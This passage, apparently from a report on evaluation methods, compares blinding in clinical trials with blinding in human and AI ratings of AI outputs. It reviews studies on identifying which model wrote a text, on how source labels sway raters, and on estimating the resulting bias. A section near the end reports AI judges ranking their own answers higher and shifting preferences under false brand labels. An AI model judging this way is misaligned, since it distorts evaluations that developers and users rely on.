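Researchers have compared blinded and unblinded trials this way on a much larger scale. The best-known study is MetaBLIND, which Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) reported in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*. It covers 1,153 trials from 142 Cochrane meta-analyses, each of which included both blinded and unblinded trials of the same question.

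Moustgaard and colleagues divided the odds ratio from unblinded trials by the odds ratio from blinded ones, so a result below 1 means that treatments looked better without blinding. The ratio was 0.91 (95% interval 0.61 to 1.34) when patients who reported their own outcomes weren't blinded, and 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) when assessors of subjective outcomes weren't blinded. The researchers were surprised to find no evidence of an average difference, and they still recommend blinding.

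*Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials* (Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 12 trials, with 3,869 patients, that each randomly assigned people to blinded and unblinded comparisons of the same treatment. Unblinded patients exaggerated the benefit by 0.56 standard deviations on average, which is more than the total benefit of many treatments. The team had earlier found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations.

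Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) pooled 47 studies of the question, including these, in *The impact of blinding on trial results*. They concluded that the average bias was modest and that most of the evidence was of low certainty. The table converts all the ratios to standard deviations by multiplying their logarithms by 0.55, a common approximation.

| Who was unblinded | Comparison | Source | Exaggeration of benefit, in standard deviations (95% interval) |
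|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Between trials | Moustgaard and colleagues | 0.05 (−0.16 to 0.27) |
| Patients | Between trials | Pitre and colleagues | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.15) |
| Patients | Within trials | Hróbjartsson and colleagues | 0.56 (0.41 to 0.71) |
| Assessors | Between trials | Moustgaard and colleagues | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.08) |
| Assessors | Within trials | Pitre and colleagues | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.12) |
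| Assessors | Within trials | Hróbjartsson and colleagues | 0.23 (0.06 to 0.40) |

#### Why the answers differ

The studies of patients measured different things. Ten of the 12 trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed compared real acupuncture, no acupuncture, and a sham that patients thought was another kind of real acupuncture. The unblinded comparison was real acupuncture against none, and the blinded one was real against sham. The bias is the difference between the two results, so in these trials it equals the whole benefit that patients reported from the sham over no acupuncture.

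The fibromyalgia trial has the same design, and the same subtraction gives the sham's 9.4-point advantage over usual care. But a patient who suspects that her cups are fake probably loses less hope than one who knows she is getting no treatment. So 0.56 is probably too high for a sham that patients recognize as fake. In the other two trials, which tested echinacea for colds and "distant healing" for chronic fatigue, the exaggeration was only 0.17, and the interval included zero.

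Comparing blinded trials with unblinded ones has its own weakness, because the trials differ in many other ways. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that trials run under everyday conditions may be less likely to use blinding and also less likely to find large benefits, which would hide a bias. Few of the trials in their sample resembled those of cupping. Of the 132 trials in the analysis of patient-reported outcomes, eight measured pain and five tested complementary medicine. The estimated ratio was also unstable, moving from 0.91 to 1.10 when they left out trials with unclear blinding.

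Blinding had probably failed in some of the "blinded" trials. If patients in both the blinded and the unblinded trials knew which treatment they were getting, the two would look alike no matter how strongly that knowledge affected the results. Researchers who check blinding often find that it has failed, so this could hide a good deal of bias.

Other studies haven't resolved the disagreement. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials*, a study of dental and other oral treatments, found effects 0.19 standard deviations larger when neither patients nor assessors were blinded. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* reports that odds ratios for side effects were about a third lower when participants weren't blinded, so the drugs looked safer. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* still calls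 the evidence from comparisons between trials mixed.

The bias probably depends on who reports the outcome and how much they expect the treatment to help. In one acupuncture trial, blinded observers timed how long people with arthritis took to stand up and walk, and leaving patients unblinded made almost no difference to that result. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against subtracting a standard correction from every unblinded trial's result. If the standard deviation is 13 points, as Lauche and colleagues assumed when planning their trial, the correction for unblinded patients could range from less than 1 point to about 7.

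### The same diagram for AI ratings

In a rating study, A is the system, B is the rater's belief about who made the output, E is how good she expects it to be, and Y is her rating. The diagram also needs C for content, such as facts and calculations, and S for style. There are then three main paths:

A → C → Y

A → S → Y

A → S → B → E → Y

A rater may give a memo a high score because its figures are right, because its layout is clear, or because she recognises her favourite system from the layout. In GDPval every system did the same tasks, so no system scored higher because its tasks were easier. The remaining problem, as in a randomised trial, is mediation, where part of the effect on the score comes through the rater's guess about which system wrote the memo.

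The content of an output may also affect which system raters believe produced it. They may credit excellent work to their favourite system and then rate it even higher, which would be the same kind of feedback as in the aspirin example.

An evaluator who wants to know which system does better work should keep the content path and remove the path through belief. Whether to keep the direct style path depends on the feature. A clear layout helps a client use a report, so an evaluator would usually want it to count. A confident tone can make a wrong answer more persuasive, so an evaluator who cares about accuracy would not want to reward it.

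Some evaluators may want the result to include the effect of raters' beliefs. A company choosing a system might reasonably care that its staff trust one brand more, because they will see the name every day. Hróbjartsson and colleagues draw a similar distinction between trials that isolate one ingredient of a treatment and trials that test the whole package in ordinary practice. The drawback is that a brand's reputation can change even when the quality of its work does not.

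The controlled direct effect for ratings is the average difference between two systems' ratings if raters expected equally good work from both. It includes the effects of content and of style that raters like. Stripping the style from the outputs would measure a different effect, because it would also remove style's direct effect on ratings. Evaluators can also change what raters believe by attaching true or false source labels, which is far easier than changing what a patient given psilocybin believes.

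Collider bias can also affect blinded ratings of AI outputs. Suppose an evaluator compares only answers that raters attributed to a famous system. The famous system's ordinary answers would be included because raters recognised their style, while a little-known rival's answers might be included only if they were unusually good. The rival would then look better than it is. Discarding every rating with a correct guess could distort the comparison similarly, so evaluators should collect the guesses but not use them to decide which ratings to keep.

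## How well people and software can tell which system wrote a response

A rater's guesses about the source are more likely to favour one system consistently if they are usually right. How often people or programs guess right depends on the task, and researchers have tested three:

- telling AI text from human text
- telling one AI system's text from another's
- naming the system without a list of candidates

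GDPval's graders compare AI work with human work, so being able to tell AI text from human text would be enough to break the blinding. Raters comparing two chatbots already know that machines wrote both answers, so they would have to tell one chatbot from the other to break it.

Success at recognizing machine-written text, telling two systems apart, or naming the system that wrote a response is weak evidence of success at the other two. Words such as "crucial" and "testament" can reveal that a machine wrote a response, but they don't distinguish Claude from ChatGPT if both overuse them. A rater may also see that two answers come from different systems without knowing which system wrote each one.

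### Sorting the outputs of five systems

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 responses from each system and used 10,000 from each to train a classifier to identify which system wrote a response. The classifier was right for 97.1% of the remaining responses, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

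To find out which features gave the systems away, the team altered the responses and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| What the classifier had to work with | Correct |
|---|---|
| The full response | 97.1% |
| The words, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| A translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| A paraphrase by another AI model | 91.4% |
| The words in random order | 88.9% |
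| The formatting, with every word masked | 73.1% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |

Much of what identifies a system is its word choice. A much simpler program that counted only words and pairs of words was right 85.5% of the time. ChatGPT used "certainly" and "overall" more often, while Claude more often used "according to" and "based on". But a Chinese translation contains none of those English phrases, so the systems must also differ in what they include.

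These results don't show how well a paraphrase would disguise a system from people. Each new classifier was trained on thousands of labelled paraphrases, but a rater who knows Claude's usual style has probably never practised recognising paraphrases of its responses.

Different versions of one model are harder to tell apart. The classifier identified which of four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 wrote a response 59.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. Raters may therefore find it harder to tell a new model from its predecessor than from a rival's model.

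#### The researchers' own attempt

Sun and his colleagues also tried to tell the systems apart themselves. When choosing between two systems, they were right only 60% to 70% of the time, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier's accuracy on pairs of systems ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%.

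The test seems to have been informal. The university's article doesn't give the number of texts, the systems compared or the number of people who tried, and the research paper doesn't report the test at all. The number of texts matters because a person tossing a coin would score at least 65% about 13% of the time with 20 texts, but almost never with 200.

Typical raters might also do better or worse than the researchers did. The researchers had presumably read many of these responses, but someone who drafts letters with Claude every day may know its writing style better.

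### Naming the developer and naming the model

More recent programs can often name the developer of the model that wrote a text without a list to choose from. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 developers. They asked five AI models to identify the source of each text. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did best, naming the right developer for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 35.1% of texts from the other eight developers' models.

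Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. For the rest, it usually named an older model from the same developer.

Some errors were consistent. The three best AI judges attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues think this fits reports that Moonshot trained its models on Claude's outputs. A human rater could make the same mistake and rate Kimi's answer higher because of Claude's reputation.

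Performance also varied widely between judges. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the right developer for only 58.8% of texts from the big three. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) reports a similar spread on political analyses. Claude scored 70.4 out of 100 without special training, and Llama scored about 24, barely above the chance level of 20. Claude recognised 79.1% of its own texts but only 62.2% of GPT's.

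Desai and colleagues asked the models to explain their answers, and many of the clues in their explanations were ones a person could learn in a few minutes. For example, GPT leaves out the comma before "and" in a list, Claude puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini gives invented people the same few common names.

#### Identifying a model from single words

Identifying the exact model is much easier with samples of its answers for comparison. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 94 models up to 96 questions such as "Name a smell", several times each, and counted the answers. Models often agree on these questions, but one that answers "petrichor" when most answer "lavender" tends to do so again. To identify an unknown model, Parikh's method calculates how likely each of the 94 models is to give the observed answers and picks the most likely one. With forty one-word answers, it was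 right 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance.

Parikh also ran a blinded check on ten of the models, using a different hosting company. The models had random code names, and the program recorded its guesses before anyone read the key. It identified all ten using the full set of questions, and eight of ten using the best twenty. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval for the perfect score goes down to 69%.

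Single words have almost no layout or tone, so a model can remain identifiable even after researchers remove everything usually called style. However, this method depends on choosing the questions. Raters see answers to ordinary requests, such as a spreadsheet, and can't use those to tally a model's favourite smells.

Parikh's program had recent samples of every candidate, while the AI judges in the study by Desai and colleagues had to rely on their training, most of which would have come before the 2026 models. Recent samples probably help people too. A rater who has used a new model for a month can compare a response with earlier ones, while a rater who hasn't may notice only that it sounds like something from OpenAI.

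### When the source predicts the preference

If people often prefer the same system's outputs, a program can predict their choices just from knowing which system wrote each one. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Style over Substance*, using a set of human judgments. Annotators had watched a video clip and chosen the more accurate of two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in it. The descriptions came from seven systems, with two different systems in each pair.

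The team built two simple predictors of the annotators' choices in 1,625 pairs of video descriptions. One used only the lengths of the two descriptions, and the other used only the names of the systems that wrote them.

Yang and colleagues scored the predictors with weighted F1. This score gives each option, here the first or second description, a rating that combines the share of predictions of that option that were right with the share of annotators' choices of that option that the program predicted. It then averages the two ratings, giving more weight to the option that annotators chose more often. With two options, the final score is usually close to the percentage correct, and random guesses score about 50 out of 100.

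Length scored 56.1 (95% confidence interval 53.3 to 59.1) and the system's identity scored 65.5 (63.1 to 67.9). A much larger AI model that could use the descriptions, video frames and sound scored only 66.8. Among pairs of similar length, identity still scored 63.6, so its score was not just due to differences in length.

This doesn't show that the annotators recognised any system. If one system wrote better descriptions, its name would predict the annotators' choices even if they couldn't tell which system wrote which description. In the diagram from the previous section, the effect could run entirely through content, or through style that the annotators liked.

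The text did contain enough information to identify the system, though. A program that counted words was right 99.5% of the time, against 14.3% by chance. The annotators could therefore have learned to recognise particular systems, but Yang and colleagues had no data on whether they did.

### Telling AI text from human text

There is much more evidence on whether people can tell AI text from human text, but it seems contradictory at first. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, who read news fragments on a website called JudgeGPT and moved a slider between "certainly machine" and "certainly human". The average ratings of human and machine text differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, and the paper concludes that people can't reliably tell them apart.

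The data don't support so strong a conclusion. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so if the judgments were split the same way, only about 46 of them concerned human text. With so few, the true difference in ratings could be roughly a third of a standard deviation. Even then, a human fragment would get a more "human" rating than a machine one only about 59% of the time, so the study does seem to rule out that the average participant could tell them apart well.

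The paper's figures also conflict. It reports a minimum of five fragments per person, but 1,054 people would then have made at least 5,270 judgments. The AI models were old, ranging from GPT-3.5 and small open models to GPT-4o.

#### People who write with AI every day

An average over the general public can hide a few people who are very good at recognizing AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave nine freelancers the same 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o. The four who didn't use AI for writing caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also labelled about half of the human ones as AI. The five who often wrote with AI caught 92.7% and mislabelled about 3% of the human articles. The non-users were nearly as confident as the frequent users, so a rater's confidence is a poor guide to her ability.

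The frequent users then judged 240 more articles, including some that the team had paraphrased or rewritten to sound human. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong only once.

Individuals were less reliable. One frequent user caught only 16.7% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, apparently misled by their informal tone. Another, who had never used Claude, caught 80% of its articles and mislabelled 30% of the human ones in that batch. Three others who were also new to Claude caught at least 96.7% of its articles, so familiarity with one system usually helped with another. This suggests they were recognising habits that AI systems share, which would help little in telling those systems apart.

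Experience in the subject may not be enough to tell AI responses from human ones. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts judged whether counselling transcripts came from a human therapist or an AI model. They were right 56% of the time, less than the 67% they would have scored by calling every transcript AI. Yet in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both therapists and members of the public did well above chance when judging written answers.

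Recognition also depends on whether anyone has tried to disguise the AI. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that people in live chats took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when researchers had told it to adopt a persona, but much less often when they hadn't. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that two raters were good at spotting AI-written survey answers, and suggests this was because the people submitting them weren't trying to hide it. Most rating studies don't disguise the AI's writing either, because evaluators want to see each system's normal output.

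#### What this means for expert raters

If graders in a study like GDPval were as good at recognizing AI writing as the frequent users in the study by Russell and colleagues, they would identify the AI file in about 95% of pairs. Graders with the non-users' accuracy would do so in about 52%. Both estimates assume that graders judge the two files in each pair separately and guess at random when both seem human or both seem AI. At 95%, blinding would fail about as badly as it did in the psilocybin trial for alcohol use, where 93.6% of patients guessed their treatment correctly.

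The real figure for GDPval could be much lower, because the graders were looking at slide decks and spreadsheets and had to grade the work as well as look for clues. The frequent users were also a small and unusual group. Russell and colleagues found one who was nearly perfect, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. Results from 2024's models also don't show whether people can recognise today's.

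Still, the JudgeGPT result isn't reliable evidence that experts who use AI every day are blinded, because their daily use makes them more like the people who could tell. Experts who never use AI might be better blinded, but they may be worse at judging whether an AI's work is useful.

### Sixteen law professors

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) carefully compared answers from professors and AI systems but did not examine how well the judges could tell who wrote them. Sixteen US professors of contract law wrote short answers to questions that students might ask in office hours. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions. The professors then judged 2,918 pairs of unlabelled answers, choosing the one they would rather give a student. Some pairs contained an answer from each AI system. In pairs with one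 AI answer and one professor's answer, the judges chose the AI answer 75.33% of the time on average, and all sixteen preferred the AI answers overall.

To hide the source, the team told the AI systems to write 50 to 108 words in most cases, to match the professors' usual length, and to avoid bullet points and filler. They also tidied the formatting of all the answers, randomised which answer appeared on the left and never asked professors to judge their own answers.

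Salinas and colleagues do not report asking the professors to guess which answers came from AI, so we don't know whether the blinding worked. The professors knew that the study compared their colleagues with AI. Their instructions warned them that apparent clues, such as "This is a great question!", did not reveal an AI answer because many professors had written similar things. The warning may have made them doubt their guesses or look for better clues.

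Two features of the design could have made recognition easier. Every pair contained at least one AI answer, and the judges saw all their pairs for one question together, so they had a good chance to notice a recurring style. The professors also aimed to write each answer in three minutes or less, without research. A hurried answer may be worse for students and also look more human, just as the black squares in GPT-5's PDFs could both lower the quality of a response and reveal its source.

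The answers were short, which leaves fewer clues about who wrote them. That may not protect the blinding much, since Sun and colleagues found that a classifier could still identify which of four small models wrote a response 93.0% of the time when they asked the models for no more than 100 words. But they tested whether software could tell AI systems apart, so their result doesn't show whether a professor could tell Gemini's answers from a colleague's.

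Salinas and colleagues checked whether the AI answers won because of how they were written. They measured length, readability, confident tone and four other features, and found that the AI systems won more often than these features predicted. This makes it less likely that the professors were rewarding a polished style, but it doesn't test whether they could recognise the systems. A professor could recognise Gemini from a turn of phrase not covered by the seven features, and then mark its answer up or down.

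We also don't know whether recognising the AI answers would have raised or lowered AI's win rate, since that depends on whether the professors judging them were impressed by AI or distrusted it. To explain the whole advantage, recognition would have had to turn about a quarter of all the comparisons with professors from losses into wins for AI, which would take a strong and widely shared bias in its favour. The study is therefore good evidence that these judges considered the AI answers at least as good as the professors', but weaker evidence that the true win rate is close to 75%.

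### People and particular systems

Setting the best figures for people and software side by side shows where evidence is missing.

| Task | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Is it AI or human? | Frequent AI users caught 92.7% of AI articles, non-users 56.7% (Russell and colleagues) | Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of AI texts (Desai and colleagues) |
| Which of two systems wrote it? | 60% to 70% correct, number of texts unknown (Carnegie Mellon University) | 97.2% to 99.9% correct (Sun and colleagues) |
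| Which developer's system wrote it, with no list? | No figure | Fable 5.2 was 99.8% correct for three developers and 35.1% for eight others (Desai and colleagues) |

The only figure in this section for how well people recognise particular AI systems comes from one sentence in a university news article. The software results come from thousands of texts and can be compared with known chance levels, and Parikh's results also include a blinded check.

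The software figures can't substitute for the missing figures on people. They show that the text contains clues to which system wrote it, but a classifier trained on 10,000 labelled answers from each system has had far more examples to learn from than any rater gets. People may not need that many, though. With only ten training examples, Sun and colleagues' classifier still picked the right one of four small models 40.3% of the time, against 25% by chance, and someone who uses Claude at work may read more than ten of its answers in a morning.

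## How much belief about the source changes a rating

Recognising a system's style biases a rating only if the rater treats that system's work differently. Researchers can measure how much raters do this by showing randomly assigned groups the same output under different source labels. Any difference between the groups' average ratings must then come from the labels or from chance.

*LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (Kang, 2026) formalizes the ideal by calling an evaluation "method-blind" if the distribution of scores, Q(score | w), depends only on the submitted output w and not on what produced it. A label experiment tests this by keeping w the same and changing its stated source. Hiding the labels can satisfy the condition without making the ratings fair, because style is part of w. If raters give higher scores to anything that sounds like Claude,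 two identical answers still get the same scores, whoever wrote them.

### Correct labels and swapped labels

Raymond Queneau's 1947 book *Exercises in Style* tells one dull story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 passages from an English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the story in the same 30 styles, such as science fiction or Cockney dialect. In 2025, 556 people each compared five pairs of passages and chose the passage in each pair that better matched the intended style.

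One group saw the passages marked only "A" and "B", with no mention of AI. Another saw correct labels, naming either Queneau and his translator or GPT-4. A third saw the same labels swapped.

| Labels | How often people chose GPT-4's version (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% (52.1 to 58.5) |
| Correct | 47.8% (44.6 to 51.0) |
| Swapped | 61.5% (58.4 to 64.6) |

Swapping the labels raised GPT-4's share of choices by 13.7 points, with an interval of roughly 9 to 18. Its share without labels was near the midpoint between the two labeled results, so correct and swapped labels each shifted choices by about 7 points, in opposite directions. The correct labels turned a modest preference for GPT-4's versions into an even split.

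These intervals are probably a little too narrow, because they match what 2,780 independent choices would give, but each person made five of the choices. One label also named a famous author, Queneau, so some people may have been deferring to him rather than to human authors in general. Haverals and Martin tried plainer labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored"), but only with AI models as the readers.

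One exercise required writing without the letter "e", a rule anyone could check. GPT-4 used the letter nine times. People chose its version 12 times out of 31 when the labels were correct, and 6 times out of 33 when the label said a human had written it. With so few people the drop may be chance, but the false label didn't lead people to choose the passage more often. Belief about the source may matter less when raters can check the work.

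### Telling people which answer came from AI

*Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025) tested material closer to everyday chatbot use than *Exercises in Style*. It used 25 popular questions from the question-and-answer sites Quora and Stack Overflow. Each of the 846 participants saw up to five questions and, for each one, chose between a human answer and one from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama. A random half of the participants saw labels showing which answer was human and which was AI. The labels were never swapped.

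Despite the paper's title, people still preferred the AI answers after learning where they came from. Disclosing the source shifted choices towards the human answers by 0.109 in log-odds. This changes the probability of choosing a human answer by at most a quarter of 0.109, or less than 3 percentage points.

Even that is uncertain, because the paper's standard error of 0.051 comes from grouping participants by gender, which gives far too few groups for the method to be reliable. If we treat all 3,206 choices as independent and assume that half came from each condition, the standard error is about 0.07. The data are then consistent with anything from a 1-point shift towards AI answers to a 6-point shift towards human ones.

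Some readers may also have guessed which answer came from the AI without a label, since the AI answers were longer on average. Seeing a label would have given them little reason to change their choice. The experiment would then underestimate the effect of belief, because it compared people who knew the source with people who had partly guessed it.

### Labels change ratings more than opinions

A label's effect may depend on which source it names. In *Label Over Logic* (2026), people's overall evaluations of a commenter averaged 3.91 with a human label, 3.15 with an AI label and 3.11 with no label. Compared with no label, the human label raised ratings and the AI label made almost no difference. Perhaps people assumed that an unlabelled comment came from a machine, or gave extra credit only when told that a person had written it.

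Labels seem to have less influence on whether a text persuades people than on their opinion of the text itself. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, surveyed 3,861 people and found that an AI label made a news article seem less accurate but did not change support for the policy it discussed. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* describes an experiment in which 1,500 Americans read AI-written policy messages labelled as AI work, as human work or not at all. The labels made no clear difference to how persuasive the messages were. Rating studies are still vulnerable, because they collect people's opinions of the text, which labels seem to affect most.

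### The same model, oversold and undersold

A label can also change how good a rater expects a system to be. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* with 162 people in the United States, who each worked with one of six models (OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and three versions of Claude).

Before starting, each participant read a page about the model they were supposedly going to use, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for 54 people. For another 54 it described a better model from the same company, and for the last 54 a worse one. Someone who read about a better model might therefore have used GPT-3.5 while believing it was GPT-5.

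The page worked as intended. On a seven-point scale of perceived intelligence, the oversold group started at 5.46, the accurately informed group at 5.33 and the undersold group at 4.79. The gap between the oversold and undersold groups was 0.66 standard deviations on this scale and 0.43 on a separate scale of usefulness and ease of use.

Everyone then did three tasks with the model and was told to spend at least five minutes on each. They tried to reproduce a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and invented funny phrases to fit sets of letters. The best entry in each task won $10.

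#### What changed and what didn't

After the tasks, the oversold group thought less of their model than before and the undersold group thought more of theirs. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap between the groups narrowed but didn't close, though they don't give its final size. They also found that opinions shifted more when the description had been less accurate. That pattern would appear even if the description no longer had any influence, because people who start with higher expectations have to lower them more to reach the same final opinion. The evidence that first impressions lasted therefore depends on the remaining gap, whose size is unknown.

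Behaviour changed too, mainly in the letter game. Oversold users sent shorter messages and sent them more often, as if they expected the model to produce a good answer if they kept asking. They also sent more messages in total. Undersold users wrote longer messages and collaborated more with the model. The phrases that oversold users submitted were about twice as close to the model's own wording.

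Using a better model led to better work, but the description of the model made no statistically significant difference to quality. GPT-5 scored the work, and its agreement with human raters was fairly low, about the same as the raters' agreement with one another.

After adjustment for the real model, the oversold group's work scored about 0.27 standard deviations higher than the undersold group's. The difference was not statistically significant, but the reported p-value implies a wide interval, from roughly 0.2 lower to almost 0.8 higher, so the study can't rule out that a flattering description helped people do better work.

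Morabito and colleagues conclude that users are rating the pitch, partly because people's opinions changed according to whether the model had met their expectations, and the quality of their work did not predict the change. But quality could still matter a good deal to the final rating, because someone who expects an excellent model and gets one has no reason to change her mind.

Expectations can also affect ratings of finished advice. *From Expectation to Evaluation* (Sun, Dillion and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with a total sample of 1,260, in which higher expectations led to better ratings for suggestions of equal quality.

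#### How far this resembles a placebo

Patients who expect a treatment to work often report more improvement, but outcomes that someone else measures may change little, as in the acupuncture trial that timed people with arthritis. Similarly, in the framing experiment, the framing clearly affected what users said about the model but had no detectable effect on their scored work.

Pain reports and ratings of AI outputs serve different purposes. A patient who hopes for relief and reports less pain may really be in less pain, which was the purpose of the treatment. A rating is supposed to measure the output, and a spreadsheet's totals are no more accurate when a rater scores it higher because she expected good work.

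A finished report also has no equivalent of natural recovery. Back pain may improve by itself over a month, but a report doesn't improve while someone reads it. The reader's expectations can't change it either, whereas users in the framing experiment could change the model's output by asking differently.

### Labels from rival AI companies

Belief about the source would bias a comparison of two chatbots if raters scored the same answer higher under Claude's name than under ChatGPT's. Few experiments address this, and none seems to have swapped the names of real rival systems in front of human raters.

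In the closest study, *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 American adults debated a chatbot over three rounds. Some read that it was DiscoveryAI, from an American company, and others that it was ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Both groups were really talking to GPT-4o, which argued against whatever view they had started with.

Before the debate, people had somewhat less confidence in the Chinese model's good intentions and integrity (a gap of 0.26 standard deviations), but they rated its competence the same. Afterwards, the two groups found it about equally objective and had moved towards its position by similar amounts, around 10 points on a 100-point scale for the whole sample. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference in persuasion of more than 0.28 standard deviations.

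This is mildly reassuring, but both companies were invented. With no track record to go on, people held different beliefs about who had made the model without expecting either company's to be more capable, like people taking two brands of vitamin E in Loewinger and colleagues' example. Real AI companies have reputations, and many raters already have a favourite.

PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* reports that people trusted a source labelled as a specialised health AI no more than one labelled as ChatGPT. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 students compared answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each shown with the system's real name. The students chose which two systems to compare, and the names were never swapped, so the effect of a system's reputation on their preferences can't be separated from the effect of its answers' quality.

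The framing experiment may be the best guide, since "GPT-3.5" and "GPT-5" are real names with different reputations. But raters saw capability scores with the name, and they never compared models from different companies. The experiment suggests that a large difference in reputation can affect raters, but it does not show how much the smaller difference between two leading systems would matter.

### Why AI judges may be different

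Many evaluators now use AI models as judges, and these often favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested whether this depends on seeing who wrote each answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the average rank the other seven gave it.

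For 200 of the questions, the researchers repeated the ranking with the names showing. Self-preference was 1.24 positions with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. If the judges had been ranking answers higher because of their own names, showing the names should have increased the bias. The slight fall suggests that the models rank their own answers higher because of something about how they are written, such as the style, layout or kind of evidence.

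Alternatively, the judges may have recognised their own work even without the names. Claude can identify its own texts much more often than chance. But recognition would have to be nearly perfect for the names to make no difference, unless seeing them also made the judges more careful to be fair. We also don't know whose rankings were more accurate, because the physicians' review of the answers was unfinished.

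Human graders need not behave this way. A model's judgments come from the same training as its answers, so it may find its own writing habits natural. A human grader hasn't written any of the answers she compares. If she favours Claude, it may be because it has served her well or because her colleagues praise it, and her loyalty is to the name. If she recognised Claude's style, that loyalty would then affect her rating, even if she didn't particularly like how Claude writes.

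Labels can sway AI judges too. When Haverals and Martin gave their labelled passages to 13 AI models, swapping the labels moved the models' choices by 34.3 points, two and a half times as much as it moved people's. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that false brand names changed AI judges' preferences by up to 50 points, with "Claude" helping a blog post and "Gemini" hurting it. But *Structured but Fragile* (2026) reports little sign that AI judges favoured their own brand when the names on cybersecurity plans were shuffled. Newer judges also vary in how they respond to labels. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 on average gave human-written documents higher marks when they were labelled as AI.

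### A rough size for the bias

The effect of belief and the rate of correct guesses together give an estimate of the bias in a blinded comparison. Suppose raters compare answers from systems A and B, and believing that an answer is A's raises its win rate by d points. A fraction p of the raters correctly guess which answer is A's, and the rest mistake B's answer for A's.

Correct guesses help A by d points and wrong ones hurt it by the same amount, so:

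Net shift in A's win rate = p × d − (1 − p) × d = (2p − 1) × d

If 65% guess correctly and d is 10 points, A gains 0.3 × 10, or 3 points. If everyone guesses at random, the two effects cancel out and the bias is zero, however strong the raters' loyalties are.

In an experiment with correct and swapped labels, d is half the gap between the results under the two kinds of label, or about 6.9 points for the literary passages. The study of question-and-answer sites had no swapped labels, so its estimate of d is the shift when the source was disclosed, at most 2.7 points.

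| Share guessing correctly | Net shift if d = 2.7 | Net shift if d = 6.9 | Net shift if d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 65% | 0.8 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 2.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |

The top row uses the previous section's estimate of how often people who never write with AI would pick out the AI file in a pair, and the bottom row uses the estimate for people who often write with AI. The middle row uses the midpoint of the Carnegie Mellon researchers' success rates in telling two AI systems apart. No experiment has measured d for that case, so the middle row's figures are only illustrations.

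A bias of 3 points would matter in a large study. With 1,980 independent comparisons, as many as GDPval collected for each model, the margin of error is about 2 points. Collecting more ratings would shrink that margin but not the bias.

#### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that every rater makes a guess. If some are unsure, the multiplier becomes the share of raters who guess right minus the share who guess wrong, which is the Bang index. With 40% right, 20% wrong and 40% unsure, a d of 10 produces a shift of 2 points.

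It also assumes that loyalty to a system is unrelated to the ability to recognise it. Suppose half the raters favour A by 10 points and the other half favour B by 10, so the average preference is zero. If A's fans use it daily and guess correctly 80% of the time, while B's fans can only guess at random, A still gains 3 points on average, because A's fans shift their comparisons by 6 points in its favour and B's fans produce no net shift.

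Right and wrong guesses may not have equal effects. In the literary study, correct labels moved choices by 7.5 points and swapped ones by 6.2. If 65% of raters guess correctly, these separate figures give a shift of 2.7 points instead of 2.1. The imbalance could be larger elsewhere, since in *Label Over Logic* the AI label had almost no effect and the human label had a large one.

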